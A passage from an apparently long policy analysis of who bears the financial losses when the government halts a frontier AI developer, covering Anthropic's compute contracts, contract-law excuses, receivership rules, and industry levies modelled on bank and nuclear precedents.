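Anthropic has $900.9 billion in compute commitments, according to the November 10 amendment to its registration statement, as reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that sum, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. At least $276.2 billion is minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic could get out of these contracts and a large one with SpaceX.

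| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | mid-2033 | The same, or Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

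The SpaceX total is much less firm than the others. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, so if it gave notice on the day of a halt, it would owe roughly $9.3 billion more. Its Broadcom-related chip leases came to about $161.2 billion in a draft prospectus, and neither side can cancel them unless there is a default, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*.

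Customers have promised Anthropic far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*), and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A complete halt would therefore end most of the revenue almost at once, while the compute bills would continue. With no revenue, the company's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover the scheduled bills for about a year and a half, before wages and other costs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, but a halt would be much worse than that scenario.

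Less is known about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for the company, most of which have no disclosed cancellation terms. Congress would need those terms to estimate what a compensation rule might cost.

### When a government order excuses the buyer

A lawyer would start with the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when an event outside its control, such as a war or a government order, prevents it from doing so. Many of these clauses do not excuse payments, because such events rarely prevent anyone from paying. Rijo's inventory of the contracts Anthropic published includes a credit agreement and a chip lease, but no cloud service agreement. The Google and Amazon minimums have some exceptions, but outsiders cannot tell whether a halt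 is one of them.

If the contract does not cover a halt, judges apply default rules. Open Casebook's *Impossibility, Impractability, and Frustration* begins with *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), which involved a contract to hire a music hall for four days of concerts. The hall burned down before the first concert, and the English court excused both sides. American courts apply similar reasoning when a new law or order forbids what a party promised to do. Lawyers call this discharge through illegality.

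That rule would not help most halted developers, because they promised to pay money and paying is still legal. The result could change if officials also ordered the cloud provider to cut the developer off. The provider could then no longer lawfully supply the capacity, so the developer would ordinarily owe nothing for it. Officials might add the provider to the order just to make the halt more secure, and so move billions of dollars of losses from the developer's shareholders to its supplier.

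Frustration of purpose gives the developer a better argument. This doctrine can excuse a buyer who is still able to pay if an unexpected event has destroyed the main purpose of the contract and both sides understood that purpose. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man hired rooms in London to watch King Edward VII's coronation procession, which the King's illness delayed. The court held that he did not owe the rest of the rent, although the rooms were still usable.

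American courts apply the doctrine narrowly. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site in California to sell new cars, and a few months later the federal government restricted car sales because of the war. The state's highest court held that he still owed the rent. He could have foreseen the restrictions, the site was still valuable, and the landlord had offered to let him sublet it.

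A halted developer looks more like the car dealer than the man who hired the rooms. It might still use the servers for models that the order does not cover, and after June 2026 it could hardly call a halt unforeseeable. Anthropic also agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", suggesting that it accepted the risk of idle capacity. Frustration would be most plausible if the contract was older, the machines were useful only for training, and the government permanently banned anyone from training. A temporary halt would usually suspend the developer's duties at most, and a developer whose own misconduct caused the halt could not rely on frustration.

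Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft does not deliver. If Microsoft stopped building after a halt, it might lose its claim to the payments for the unfinished part. To protect the claim, it might have to finish a data centre that nobody needed. A statute could avoid this waste by letting the supplier stop work and claim its loss, minus the construction costs it saved.

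### Why the supplier usually cannot claim from the government

A supplier that loses a contract because of a halt might sue the government for a taking. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) makes such a suit very difficult to win. Omnia had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate at less than the market price. In October 1917, before the mill had delivered any of it, the government requisitioned the mill's entire production for the war. The Court agreed that Omnia's contract was property, but held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it.

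The justices also worried about the cost. The government had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, and under Omnia's theory it would have owed money on an "appalling number" of contracts. The same concern would apply to halting a large AI developer, which could disrupt contracts with thousands of customers and suppliers. A cloud provider's claim would be even weaker than Omnia's in one respect, because the government would not be using the servers and the provider could rent them to somebody else.

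The government would probably have to pay if it took over a developer's cloud contract for its own benefit. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), a company had ordered a ship and paid part of the price. The government requisitioned the unfinished ship, the materials, and the benefit of those payments. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's place and taken its contract rights. If the armed forces took over a developer's reserved servers at the old price, the developer could claim the difference between that price and what the capacity was worth.

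### Cancelling contracts in a receivership

Suppliers will therefore mostly depend on the developer for payment. If the developer fails and Congress has copied the finance law, the receiver can reduce suppliers' claims by repudiating their contracts, which means cancelling them and leaving the suppliers with limited claims for damages. Section 5390(c) of the U.S. Code lets the FDIC repudiate any contract it considers burdensome, if doing so would help wind up the company in an orderly way.

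| Arrangement | What the other party can claim |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Direct losses as of the takeover, excluding lost profits and opportunities |
| Loan or bond | At least the amount lent, plus interest up to the takeover |
| Lease of property to the company | Rent until the cancellation takes effect, and earlier unpaid rent, but no damages for the remaining term |
| Services the receiver uses after the takeover | The contract price, as an administrative expense |

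A developer could obtain the same chips through a cloud contract, a lease or a loan, and the supplier's claim would differ in each case. An equipment lessor that expected five more years of rent would have a strong reason to argue that its lease was really a loan. Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic already works partly like a loan, because Broadcom accepts notes in place of cash rent. When Anthropic pays a quarter's rent with a note, that rent becomes a debt, which the receiver could not reduce below the amount owed. Broadcom would still have no claim for later years' rent.

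The ban on lost profits is also unclear. If a cloud provider must re-let its servers at a lower price, it would claim the difference as a direct loss, while the receiver would call it lost profit. The statute's wording favors the receiver, because it expressly includes the reasonable cost of finding a replacement in the damages for certain financial contracts, such as swaps, and has no such wording for ordinary contracts.

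For the first 90 days, the other party generally cannot end its contract with the company without the receiver's consent, even if the contract allows it to leave when the company becomes insolvent. This could matter for safety as well as money. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve its weights and records, but these may be on a cloud provider's servers, and the provider might destroy them if it closed an unpaid account.

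The receiver must pay for services it uses in this period, ahead of ordinary creditors. On a $12 billion-a-year contract, 90 days would cost about $3 billion. If the receiver needed only storage and a few servers, it would want to pay only for those, but the provider could reply that the contract required payment for everything. Both sides could cite the statute, which provides for payment "under the terms of the contract for the services performed". A careful receiver would quickly cancel the large contract and sign a small one for storage.

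Some contracts may be worth keeping. If rents have risen since the developer signed, a rival might pay $14 billion a year for capacity that costs the developer $12 billion, a gain of $10 billion over five years before discounting. The FDIC can transfer a failed finance company's contracts without the other party's consent. A receiver with the same power over an AI developer could sell the cloud contract for the benefit of the developer's creditors.

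### One contract and four possible claims

The developer in the earlier valuation example has $12 billion left for unsecured creditors after the halt. It owes $15 billion in total to its bondholders and on the lender's unsecured claim. Its cloud contract has five years and $60 billion left to run, and the developer is up to date on its payments. The supplier can re-let the capacity for 70% of the contract price, but it has spent $5 billion on preparations for this developer that no other tenant will pay for.

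| What the supplier can claim | Supplier's claim | Cents on the dollar for all unsecured creditors | Supplier receives | Lender and bondholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full price | $60bn | 16 | $9.6bn | $2.4bn |
| The shortfall after re-letting | $18bn | 36 | $6.5bn | $5.5bn |
| Direct spending only | $5bn | 60 | $3bn | $9bn |
| Unpaid bills only, because the law discharges the contract | $0 | 80 | $0 | $12bn |

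The lender and bondholders could receive between $2.4 billion and $12 billion, depending on a rule about a contract they are not party to, so they would have good reason to contest the supplier's claim.

The full price is hard to justify when the supplier can find another tenant. If a solvent developer paid all $60 billion and the supplier kept $42 billion of new rent, the supplier would collect $102 billion for capacity it had agreed to provide for $60 billion. But the supplier could cite disputes over natural gas in the 1980s, when some American courts treated payment under a take-or-pay contract as one of two ways for the buyer to perform. The seller was therefore claiming an agreed price, and had no duty to reduce it by finding another customer. A statutory duty to look for another tenant would resolve the question.

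The $18 billion shortfall is the best measure of what the supplier has lost. Limiting the claim to $5 billion helps the other creditors, but suppliers would respond by asking for deposits, collateral or higher prices before they built anything. Large cloud companies could absorb such a limit more easily than small ones. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers' own revenue. The contracts came to 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 39% for the network company Akamai, and about 23 times revenue for Nscale, a newer data-centre company. A halt that cancelled Nscale's contract could bankrupt Nscale too.

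### Whether the limits override the guarantee

An ordinary liquidation has no general ban on claims for lost profits. When a bankruptcy trustee abandons a cloud contract, the supplier can usually claim ordinary contract damages, which would be $18 billion in the example. A receiver that allowed only $5 billion of that claim might therefore pay the supplier less than it would have received in chapter 7, which the no-worse-off guarantee forbids.

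In the earlier example, unsecured creditors would have received 61 cents on the dollar if the developer had closed on the day of the halt with its weights sealed. With the supplier's claim cut to $5 billion, the receiver pays everyone 60 cents. The top-up then depends on which claim the valuer uses in the imagined liquidation.

| How the valuer calculates the guarantee | Supplier ends up with | Lender and bondholders end up with | Government pays |
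|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier claims $18bn in the imagined liquidation | $10.9bn | $9.1bn | $8bn |
| The supplier claims $5bn in the imagined liquidation | $5bn | $15bn | $8bn |
| The 61-cent rate applies to the supplier's $5bn claim | $3bn | $9.1bn | $0.1bn |

The wording of the statute favours the supplier's $18 billion claim. The guarantee is calculated as if the FDIC had never become receiver, and only a receiver can use the special limit on damages. The FDIC could object that Congress would not have written such a limit only for the guarantee to cancel it. But the limit would still have some effect when a receiver raised more than a liquidation would have, because the supplier's share of the extra money would be based on its smaller claim.

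The conflict could even cost the government money if the supplier had leased equipment to the developer, because the receiver would then allow no damages for the remaining term. The lender and bondholders would share the whole $12 billion, more than their guaranteed minimum, but the lessor could still demand the $10.9 billion that chapter 7 would have paid it. Unless the receiver had held money back, the government would owe $10.9 billion instead of $8 billion. Congress could avoid this by using the same measure of damages in the receivership and in the imagined liquidation.

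### Obeying an order as a defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put national defence orders first, and it protects companies that break contracts by complying. Under section 4557 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection would not have applied to the export-control letter of June 2026, which the Commerce Department issued under different powers.

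Courts have read the protection broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker delivered jets late because it filled military orders for the Vietnam War first. A federal appeals court held that the company could rely on informal government requests as well as formal orders. That reading would help an AI developer that withdrew a model after a phone call from the White House, before any written order.

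A similar clause in a halting statute would protect a developer from customers whose service it had cut off. It would also protect a cloud provider that officials had told to disconnect the developer. The clause would be less likely to excuse the developer's minimum payments, because an order to stop a model does not prevent the developer from paying its suppliers. The developer could argue that the order had indirectly caused the missed payments by destroying its revenue. If a court agreed, the developer could keep its cash while its suppliers went unpaid.

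This kind of protection does not compensate anybody. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange asked the government to reimburse them for settling lawsuits by Vietnam veterans. The Supreme Court refused because the Act gives companies a defence but does not promise to cover their costs. If Congress protected AI developers this way, it would still have to decide whether to help the customers who could no longer sue.

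### Suppliers that own part of the developer

Amazon has far more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as its supplier. At the end of September, it valued its holding at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion in notes that it can convert into shares. The total was more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. Most of the notes' value comes from the right to convert, and Zinner put the principal of Amazon's unconverted loans at $6.2 billion. If a halt made the shares worthless, Amazon would be a creditor for roughly $6.2 billion, so a rule that protected only creditors would leave most of its loss uncovered.

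Amazon may recover that principal more easily than an ordinary bondholder could. When the loans fall due, it can choose to be repaid by reducing what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If an investor-supplier owed a failed developer $2 billion, it could set off that debt and recover $2 billion of its loan in full, while other unsecured creditors might receive 36 cents on the dollar. A receiver with the FDIC's powers could override this right of setoff by selling the assets free of it.

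The finance law also lets the receiver recover some payments that a company made to creditors while it was insolvent. These are normally payments made in the 90 days before the receivership, but the period is a year for insiders, such as directors and people who control the company. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares and have agreed to limit their stakes to 12% and 14.99%, although each can waive its limit. They could argue that they are not insiders, so the receiver might be unable to recover a large payment made to either of them four months before the receivership. An AI statute could prevent this by treating any supplier that owns more than, for example, 10% of a developer as an insider.

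These companies have also promised Anthropic money that a receiver might want. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and Amazon up to $15 billion. As receiver for a finance company, the FDIC can enforce such promises if it repays the money as an administrative expense. But much of this money depends on revenue and capacity targets that a halted developer would probably miss.

A compensation rule that covered contracts but not shares would encourage investor-suppliers to take more of their return through minimum payments. Congress could discourage this by ranking their claims for cancelled capacity behind everyone else's. In the example, the lender and bondholders would then receive $12 billion and the supplier nothing. This ranking would be harsh on a supplier with a very small stake, and it might deter cloud companies from investing at all. A milder rule would exclude investor-suppliers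 from any compensation beyond the liquidation value.

### Customers who paid in advance or depend on the service

If a halt prevents the developer from providing a service, a customer that has paid for a year can usually ask for a refund of the unused part. If the developer is insolvent, the refund becomes an unsecured claim. Chapter 7 gives individuals priority for deposits on personal and household services, up to a few thousand dollars each. The finance law's ranking has no such category, so someone with a prepaid personal subscription would depend on the guarantee to cover the shortfall.

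A business that built its product around a halted model would have trouble recovering its lost sales or the cost of rewriting its software. The government's order would normally excuse the developer from providing the service, and *Omnia* would be a serious obstacle to a claim against the government. Kahn reported that Anthropic has been encouraging businesses to sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending in return for lower prices. A customer that lost such a discount would be in much the same position as Omnia, which lost its right to cheap steel.

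If a halt removed one model and left the others on sale, as in June 2026, a business with a minimum spending commitment might have to keep paying because it could still use the remaining models. It would have as much trouble proving that its contract was frustrated as the developer would have against its cloud provider. A statute could let customers leave without penalty if the halted model accounted for most of their use.

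Refunds would be one of the simplest losses for Congress to cover, because the developer's records show who has paid and how much service they have received. They should also cost much less than the $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn in June, since customers pay for much of that service only as they receive it. Hospitals and other customers that cannot switch quickly may need service more than money. A halt order could allow them a few weeks of limited access to an older model that officials considered safe, with the receiver or developer paying for the servers.

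## Recovering the cost from the industry

Under the finance rule, the Treasury lends the money for top-ups, and other large finance companies repay whatever the failed company's assets do not cover. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, claimants would not have to wait for the industry to pay. But a handful of developers would share a bill that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Borrowing from the Treasury

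The Orderly Liquidation Fund is a Treasury account that holds no money in advance. Once the FDIC becomes receiver of a finance company, it can borrow through the fund to pay top-ups and keep essential operations running, if the Treasury Secretary accepts its liquidation plan. Under section 5390(n) of the U.S. Code, the interest rate on this borrowing must be higher than the average on corporate debt of similar length.

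For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the company's total assets, as reported in its latest financial statement. The limit then becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. If a company had $200 billion of assets on its books, the FDIC could borrow up to $20 billion in the first month. If the available assets were worth $150 billion, the limit would then rise to $135 billion. Before lending under the higher limit, the Treasury must agree with the FDIC on a repayment schedule showing that asset sales and charges on the industry will cover the loan and interest.

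This limit would work less well for AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maximum obligation limitation* excludes assets the company cannot legally sell, which would rule out sealed weights. The halted developer in the valuation example has $12 billion of cash and $15 billion of chips left, so the FDIC's formula would allow a loan of up to $24.3 billion. That would cover the $8 billion top-up, but counting the weights at $40 billion would raise the limit to $60.3 billion. A finance company's assets are normally the main source of repayment, but a halt order makes an AI developer's main asset unsaleable, so a better limit would depend on what the other developers can afford.

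The FDIC must repay each loan within 60 months. The Treasury Secretary can approve a longer period if collecting the money on time would seriously harm the financial system.

### Who repays the loan

If the company's assets do not cover the debt, the FDIC first recovers money from creditors it paid extra under its power to treat some creditors better than others. These creditors must return anything they received beyond their share of the liquidation proceeds, except payments that were necessary to start or continue operations essential to the receivership.

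In the earlier finance example, the receiver paid suppliers their $10 billion in full and then owed other creditors a $6 billion top-up. The suppliers were essential, so they keep the money and the industry pays the $6 billion. If the receiver had paid the same amount to lenders just to limit losses on a sale, it could take back about $4 billion and leave them with their guaranteed $6 billion. The industry would then pay $2 billion.

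The FDIC can also recover up to two years' pay from executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the company's failure. That may deter recklessness, but it would cover little of a bill this large.

The FDIC charges the rest to financial companies with at least $50 billion of assets and to any smaller nonbank financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. Larger and riskier companies pay higher rates. In setting the rates, the FDIC must consider how much each company would benefit from an orderly liquidation and whether it created risks in the previous ten years that contributed to the failure. It must also allow for other industry charges the company pays, and collect more in good economic times than in bad. No company has ever had to pay this charge.

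### What banks paid after the 2023 failures

Banks have paid a similar charge under older law. When regulators protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023, they used an exception that lets the FDIC spend more than the cheapest solution would cost. Banks must repay any resulting loss through a special assessment (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

For eight quarters, the FDIC charged each banking group 3.36 basis points (0.0336%) a quarter on the uninsured deposits it held at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. A group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits paid $33.6 million a quarter. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023) reports that the FDIC aimed the charge at the banks that had benefited most from the rescue, and that no bank with less than $5 billion of assets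 had to pay. Only 114 banking groups owed anything, although the country had more than 4,000 insured banks.

The amount to recover kept changing. The FDIC (2023) estimated the loss at $16.3 billion when it approved the charge in November. The estimate rose to $19.2 billion by March 2024 and fell to $16.7 billion by September 2025, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025). To avoid collecting too much, the agency cut the rate for the eighth payment, due in March 2026, to 2.97 basis points. It also promised to reduce banks' regular insurance premiums if they had overpaid, or to charge them once more if they had underpaid. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, supported the correction but called the original rule "flawed in several respects".

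The largest uncertainty was a $1.71 billion claim by the trust that succeeded Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. The FDIC had counted the claim as a loss, but a federal judge rejected it in August 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). If that decision becomes final, banks could get back roughly a tenth of what they paid.

The FDIC showed that it can recover a large loss from an industry without bankrupting the companies that pay. The first payment was due 15 months after the failures, and the banks could not reduce their bills by moving deposits, because the base date had already passed. But the FDIC's estimates of the loss stayed within a few billion dollars of one another, whereas the bill in the AI example ranges from $8 billion to $321 billion depending on the baseline. Congress would have to set that baseline before anyone could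 plan for the charge.

### The charge on nuclear operators

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers an industry that is closer to AI in one respect, because it has a small number of dangerous facilities. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owner of every large reactor pays an equal share of the excess.

The Code of Federal Regulations limits this charge to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, and to $24,714,000 in any one year, so an owner could take seven years to pay in full. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the charge could raise about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% and the site's own insurance would bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

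Reactor owners must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow or accounts showing enough spare cash. If an owner still fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf and take a lien, or legal claim, over all its property. The NRC can also suspend and eventually terminate the owner's licence.

No one has tested this part of the scheme. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total payments after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island at about $71 million, which private insurance covered. Critics regard the limit on liability as an unjustified subsidy. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide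 whether to pay for any damage above that amount.

The nuclear scheme also pays different people than an AI top-up would. Nuclear operators compensate members of the public harmed by an accident, and in return get a limit on their own liability. AI developers would compensate a competitor's lenders and suppliers, and would get no such limit unless Congress added one.

### Paying before or after a halt

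Congress considered collecting money in advance when it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act. The House's 2009 bill would have built a fund of up to $150 billion from charges on large finance companies, and a later Senate bill included a $50 billion version. Opponents called these bailout funds and argued that ready money would tempt officials to rescue companies. The Senate dropped its fund in 2010, and the final law charges companies only after a failure.

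Supporters of advance payment had a good argument that it is fairer, because a company that fails after paying into a fund for years has contributed to the cost of its own failure. If the industry pays afterwards, the failed company contributes nothing and the surviving companies may have to pay during a crisis. An advance fund can also charge riskier companies more while they can still change their behaviour. Speed is a weaker argument for an advance fund, because a Treasury loan can reach claimants just as quickly.

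The same trade-off would arise in AI. If the industry spent $33 billion a year on development and paid 2.4% of that into a fund, the fund would hold about $8 billion after ten years, before interest. A developer responsible for a fifth of the spending would have contributed about $1.6 billion by the time officials halted it. But the money would go unused if officials never halted a developer, and it might be far too little if they halted one in the second year. A small fund for wages and refunds, with a charge after the halt to cover larger claims, would limit both problems.

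### What to charge developers on

The FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI, contains size tiers that Congress could use to decide who pays. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. By early September it had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the other halting bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

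The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures revenue and development spending over the previous 36 months and counts a developer together with its affiliates.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue | Development spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | more than 10²⁶ operations for one model | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | the same | more than $50m | at least $1bn |
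| Very large frontier developer | the same | more than $5bn | at least $10bn |

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew only after a new finding. Those limits might keep many claims small. The summary includes neither compensation nor a charge on other developers, so Congress would have to add both.

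Revenue is the easiest base to audit and a reasonable guide to what a company can afford. However, the bill's revenue test counts everything a developer and its affiliates earn. Google would owe most of its share because of advertising, while a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale would pay nothing. Counting only AI revenue would exclude the advertising but still charge the laboratory nothing, and it would give companies that sell many products a reason to record AI income as something else.

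Training compute is more closely related to danger, but it is a poor guide to ability to pay. It also becomes less informative when developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A charge on compute might also fall heavily on a company that trained one huge, unsuccessful model.

Development spending is probably the best of the three. A laboratory with no revenue still spends money, and the bill counts that spending however the company accounts for it. But the bill's definition includes security and evaluation, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe more. Congress should exclude those costs. It should also price computing consistently, because Google can use its own chips at cost while Anthropic pays a supplier's profit margin for the same capacity.

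Congress could also follow the finance law and charge riskier developers more. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed outside organisations to assess their handling of catastrophic risk, and a good assessment could earn a lower rate. But a 20% discount on a $3.2 billion charge is worth $640 million, which would give a developer a strong reason to hire a lenient assessor. It would be safer for the government to assign the assessor whenever the result affected the charge.

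### Dividing an $8 billion top-up

Suppose five other developers have spent a combined $100 billion on development over the previous 36 months, and must cover the $8 billion that the guarantee owes the halted developer's creditors when the valuer treats the weights as sealed. A flat 8% charge on that spending would raise the money. The table compares this flat charge with one that exempts each developer's first $5 billion of spending, as the FDIC did for uninsured deposits, and with the equal shares that nuclear operators pay.

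| Development spending | Single rate | First $5bn exempt | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | $3.2bn | $3.73bn | $1.6bn |
| $30bn | $2.4bn | $2.67bn | $1.6bn |
| $15bn | $1.2bn | $1.07bn | $1.6bn |
| $10bn | $0.8bn | $0.53bn | $1.6bn |
| $5bn | $0.4bn | nothing | $1.6bn |

Equal shares would cost the smallest developer the equivalent of almost a third of its three-year spending, which might drive it out of business. The exemption protects that company and avoids a sudden jump in the charge for a developer that grows just past a threshold. If Congress instead charged only the bill's very large tier, a company that had spent $9.9 billion would pay nothing, while one that had spent $10 billion could owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

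Repaying the $8 billion in five equal annual payments at 6% interest would cost the group about $1.9 billion a year. That is under 6% of its average development spending of $33.3 billion a year, so the charge would be a burden but probably would not ruin any member.

To recover a $300 billion payment to shareholders at the single rate, the government would have to charge the largest developer $120 billion and the smallest $15 billion, three times what each had spent on development in three years. With interest, the five developers would pay about $71 billion a year, more than twice their annual development spending. If Congress capped the charge at 10% of that spending to protect them, they would pay about $3.3 billion a year. Interest on the debt would start at $18 billion a year, so the Treasury would never recover its money.

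Paying shareholders $100 billion, the figure for buyers who knew about the danger, would still take about 70% of the group's annual development spending for five years. Real companies are larger than the invented ones in this example. Anthropic alone has more than $70 billion of compute bills due in a year. But shareholders' claims would also be larger, since the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for is almost five times the example's $300 billion.

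### Too few payers, some of which may be halted

The 2023 charge averaged about $147 million per banking group. In the AI example, the average is $1.6 billion, and one company pays 40% of the total under the single rate. That company could delay the whole recovery by suing over its bill.

The remaining payers could also be in trouble. If officials halted the largest one before it paid anything, the other four would have to pay 13.3% of their three-year spending instead of 8%. If the halted company's creditors also needed an $8 billion top-up, the rate would reach 26.7%. If officials halted the whole industry, nobody would have enough revenue to pay, and creditors' claims would be at their largest.

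The nuclear industry's annual limit on payments would keep the charge from bankrupting another developer, and its yearly proof of funds would let regulators see which developers could not pay. The NRC's lien would suit AI developers less well. If a developer that owed the charge was also halted, the government's lien on its property would rank ahead of its unsecured creditors, who would then pay part of the cost of the first halt. Congress could avoid this by cancelling a developer's unpaid instalments once officials halt it, although the Treasury would then bear the loss.

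### Charging careful companies for a rival's failure

A developer that had followed every safety rule could reasonably object to repaying a reckless competitor's lenders. Large banks have less reason to object to a similar charge, since they arguably gain when the government prevents a wider panic. The finance law takes into account who benefits as well as who caused the problem, and on that basis the case for charging other AI developers is mixed.

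Rivals benefit most when officials halt only one company. Suppose the halted developer's customers would have brought in $6 billion of profit a year, and the five other developers win half of that business at the same margin. Their extra $3 billion a year would cover the $8 billion in less than three years, before interest. But each rival's gain would not match its bill. One rival might win most of the customers while another, which sold a different kind of model, won none. A foreign developer with no American assets might win customers and escape the charge.

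Congress could base the charge on each company's revenue growth after the halt. But revenue in this industry can rise by half in a quarter without a halt, so it would be hard to tell how much of the growth the halt caused. The charge would also discourage rivals from serving the halted developer's customers.

Rivals that expect to gain from a halt have a reason to press for one. Amazon and at least five other companies called officials before the June 2026 order. Whatever their motives, making competitors help pay for a halt would give them less reason to exaggerate a danger, but it would also make them slower to report a real one. Exempting a company whose warning proved correct would help, but a developer facing a $3.2 billion bill might then report every weakness it could find.

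Charging every developer might encourage them to monitor each other's safety, since they would share liability. They could share test results or agree on common standards. However, five fierce competitors may not share much information, and antitrust law could limit their cooperation. The case for charging careful companies is therefore strongest when they gain the halted developer's customers, and weakest when they could neither have prevented the danger nor profited from the halt.

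### Constitutional limits on retroactive charges

In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge on a company for something it had done decades earlier. A 1992 law required past and present coal companies to pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold the subsidiary, but the law made Eastern responsible for more than 1,000 miners who had worked for it before 1965. Its total bill might have been $50 million to $100 million.

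Five justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional as applied to Eastern, but disagreed about why. Four thought it was a taking, because it imposed a severe retroactive burden that the company could not have anticipated and was out of proportion to its past conduct. Justice Kennedy thought the law violated due process but was not a taking, because a general duty to pay money does not take any particular property. The four dissenters agreed with him that the takings clause did not apply, and would have upheld the law. Because five justices rejected the takings argument, a developer challenging an industry charge would do better to rely on due process.

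The government could cite *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld charges on employers that withdrew from underfunded pension plans, partly because the employers had known that withdrawing might cost them money. The Maine National Bank case, in which the FDIC charged a healthy bank for the failure of another in its group, also helps the government. But the court there relied on the banks' common ownership and on a long history of regulation, neither of which applies to competing AI developers.

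Timing would matter most. If Congress halted a developer and only then passed a law charging its rivals on three years of past spending, the rivals could argue that their position resembled Eastern's, although they would still be in the business being charged. A standby statute that set the formula and a maximum rate before any halt would be much safer. The FDIC based its charge on deposits from before the 2023 failures, but banks already knew that the law required them to repay such losses. Congress could likewise base its charge on development spending from the last full year before a halt, provided it had created the charge by then.

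### Cloud companies, insurers and taxpayers

Congress could spread the cost by charging the companies that sell chips and cloud capacity. If these sales were worth $200 billion a year, a levy of about 1% would cover the $1.9 billion a year that the $8 billion top-up requires, but the $300 billion payment would require a levy of more than 35%. Suppliers would probably pass much of the levy on in higher prices, so developers would still pay in rough proportion to the computing they use, but hospitals and universities that use the same chips for research would pay too.

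Suppliers may also lose heavily from the halt itself. Broadcom, for example, could owe up to $29 billion on one chip lease. Google is a developer, supplier, shareholder and guarantor, so charging it in every role would make it pay several times for one event. A supplier levy makes more sense if the compensation rule covers suppliers' cloud contracts, because the companies paying the levy would then also be protected.

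Insurance would make each developer or lender pay for its own risk in advance. An insurer could demand safety tests and refuse to cover a model that failed them. But insurers prefer many small, unrelated risks, and a halt could cause huge losses at several developers at once. After almost 70 years, private insurance for the nuclear industry still covers only $500 million a site, one-sixteenth of the $8 billion top-up. The government could require developers to buy a similar first layer of insurance, which would pay wages and refunds quickly while regulators calculated the industry's share of the rest.

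Only taxpayers could fund a very large payment. A $300 billion payment would cost about $2,200 per American household. That money would go to shareholders, and the fairness argument for sharing costs that widely is weakest for them.

The Treasury would still have to cover what developers could not pay. Price-Anderson leaves losses above its limit for a later Congress to address, which protects the public budget but leaves victims unsure how much they will receive. If an AI statute did the same, lenders could not count on recovering more than the industry could afford, so they would charge higher interest to cover the risk of losing the rest.

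## Deciding claims

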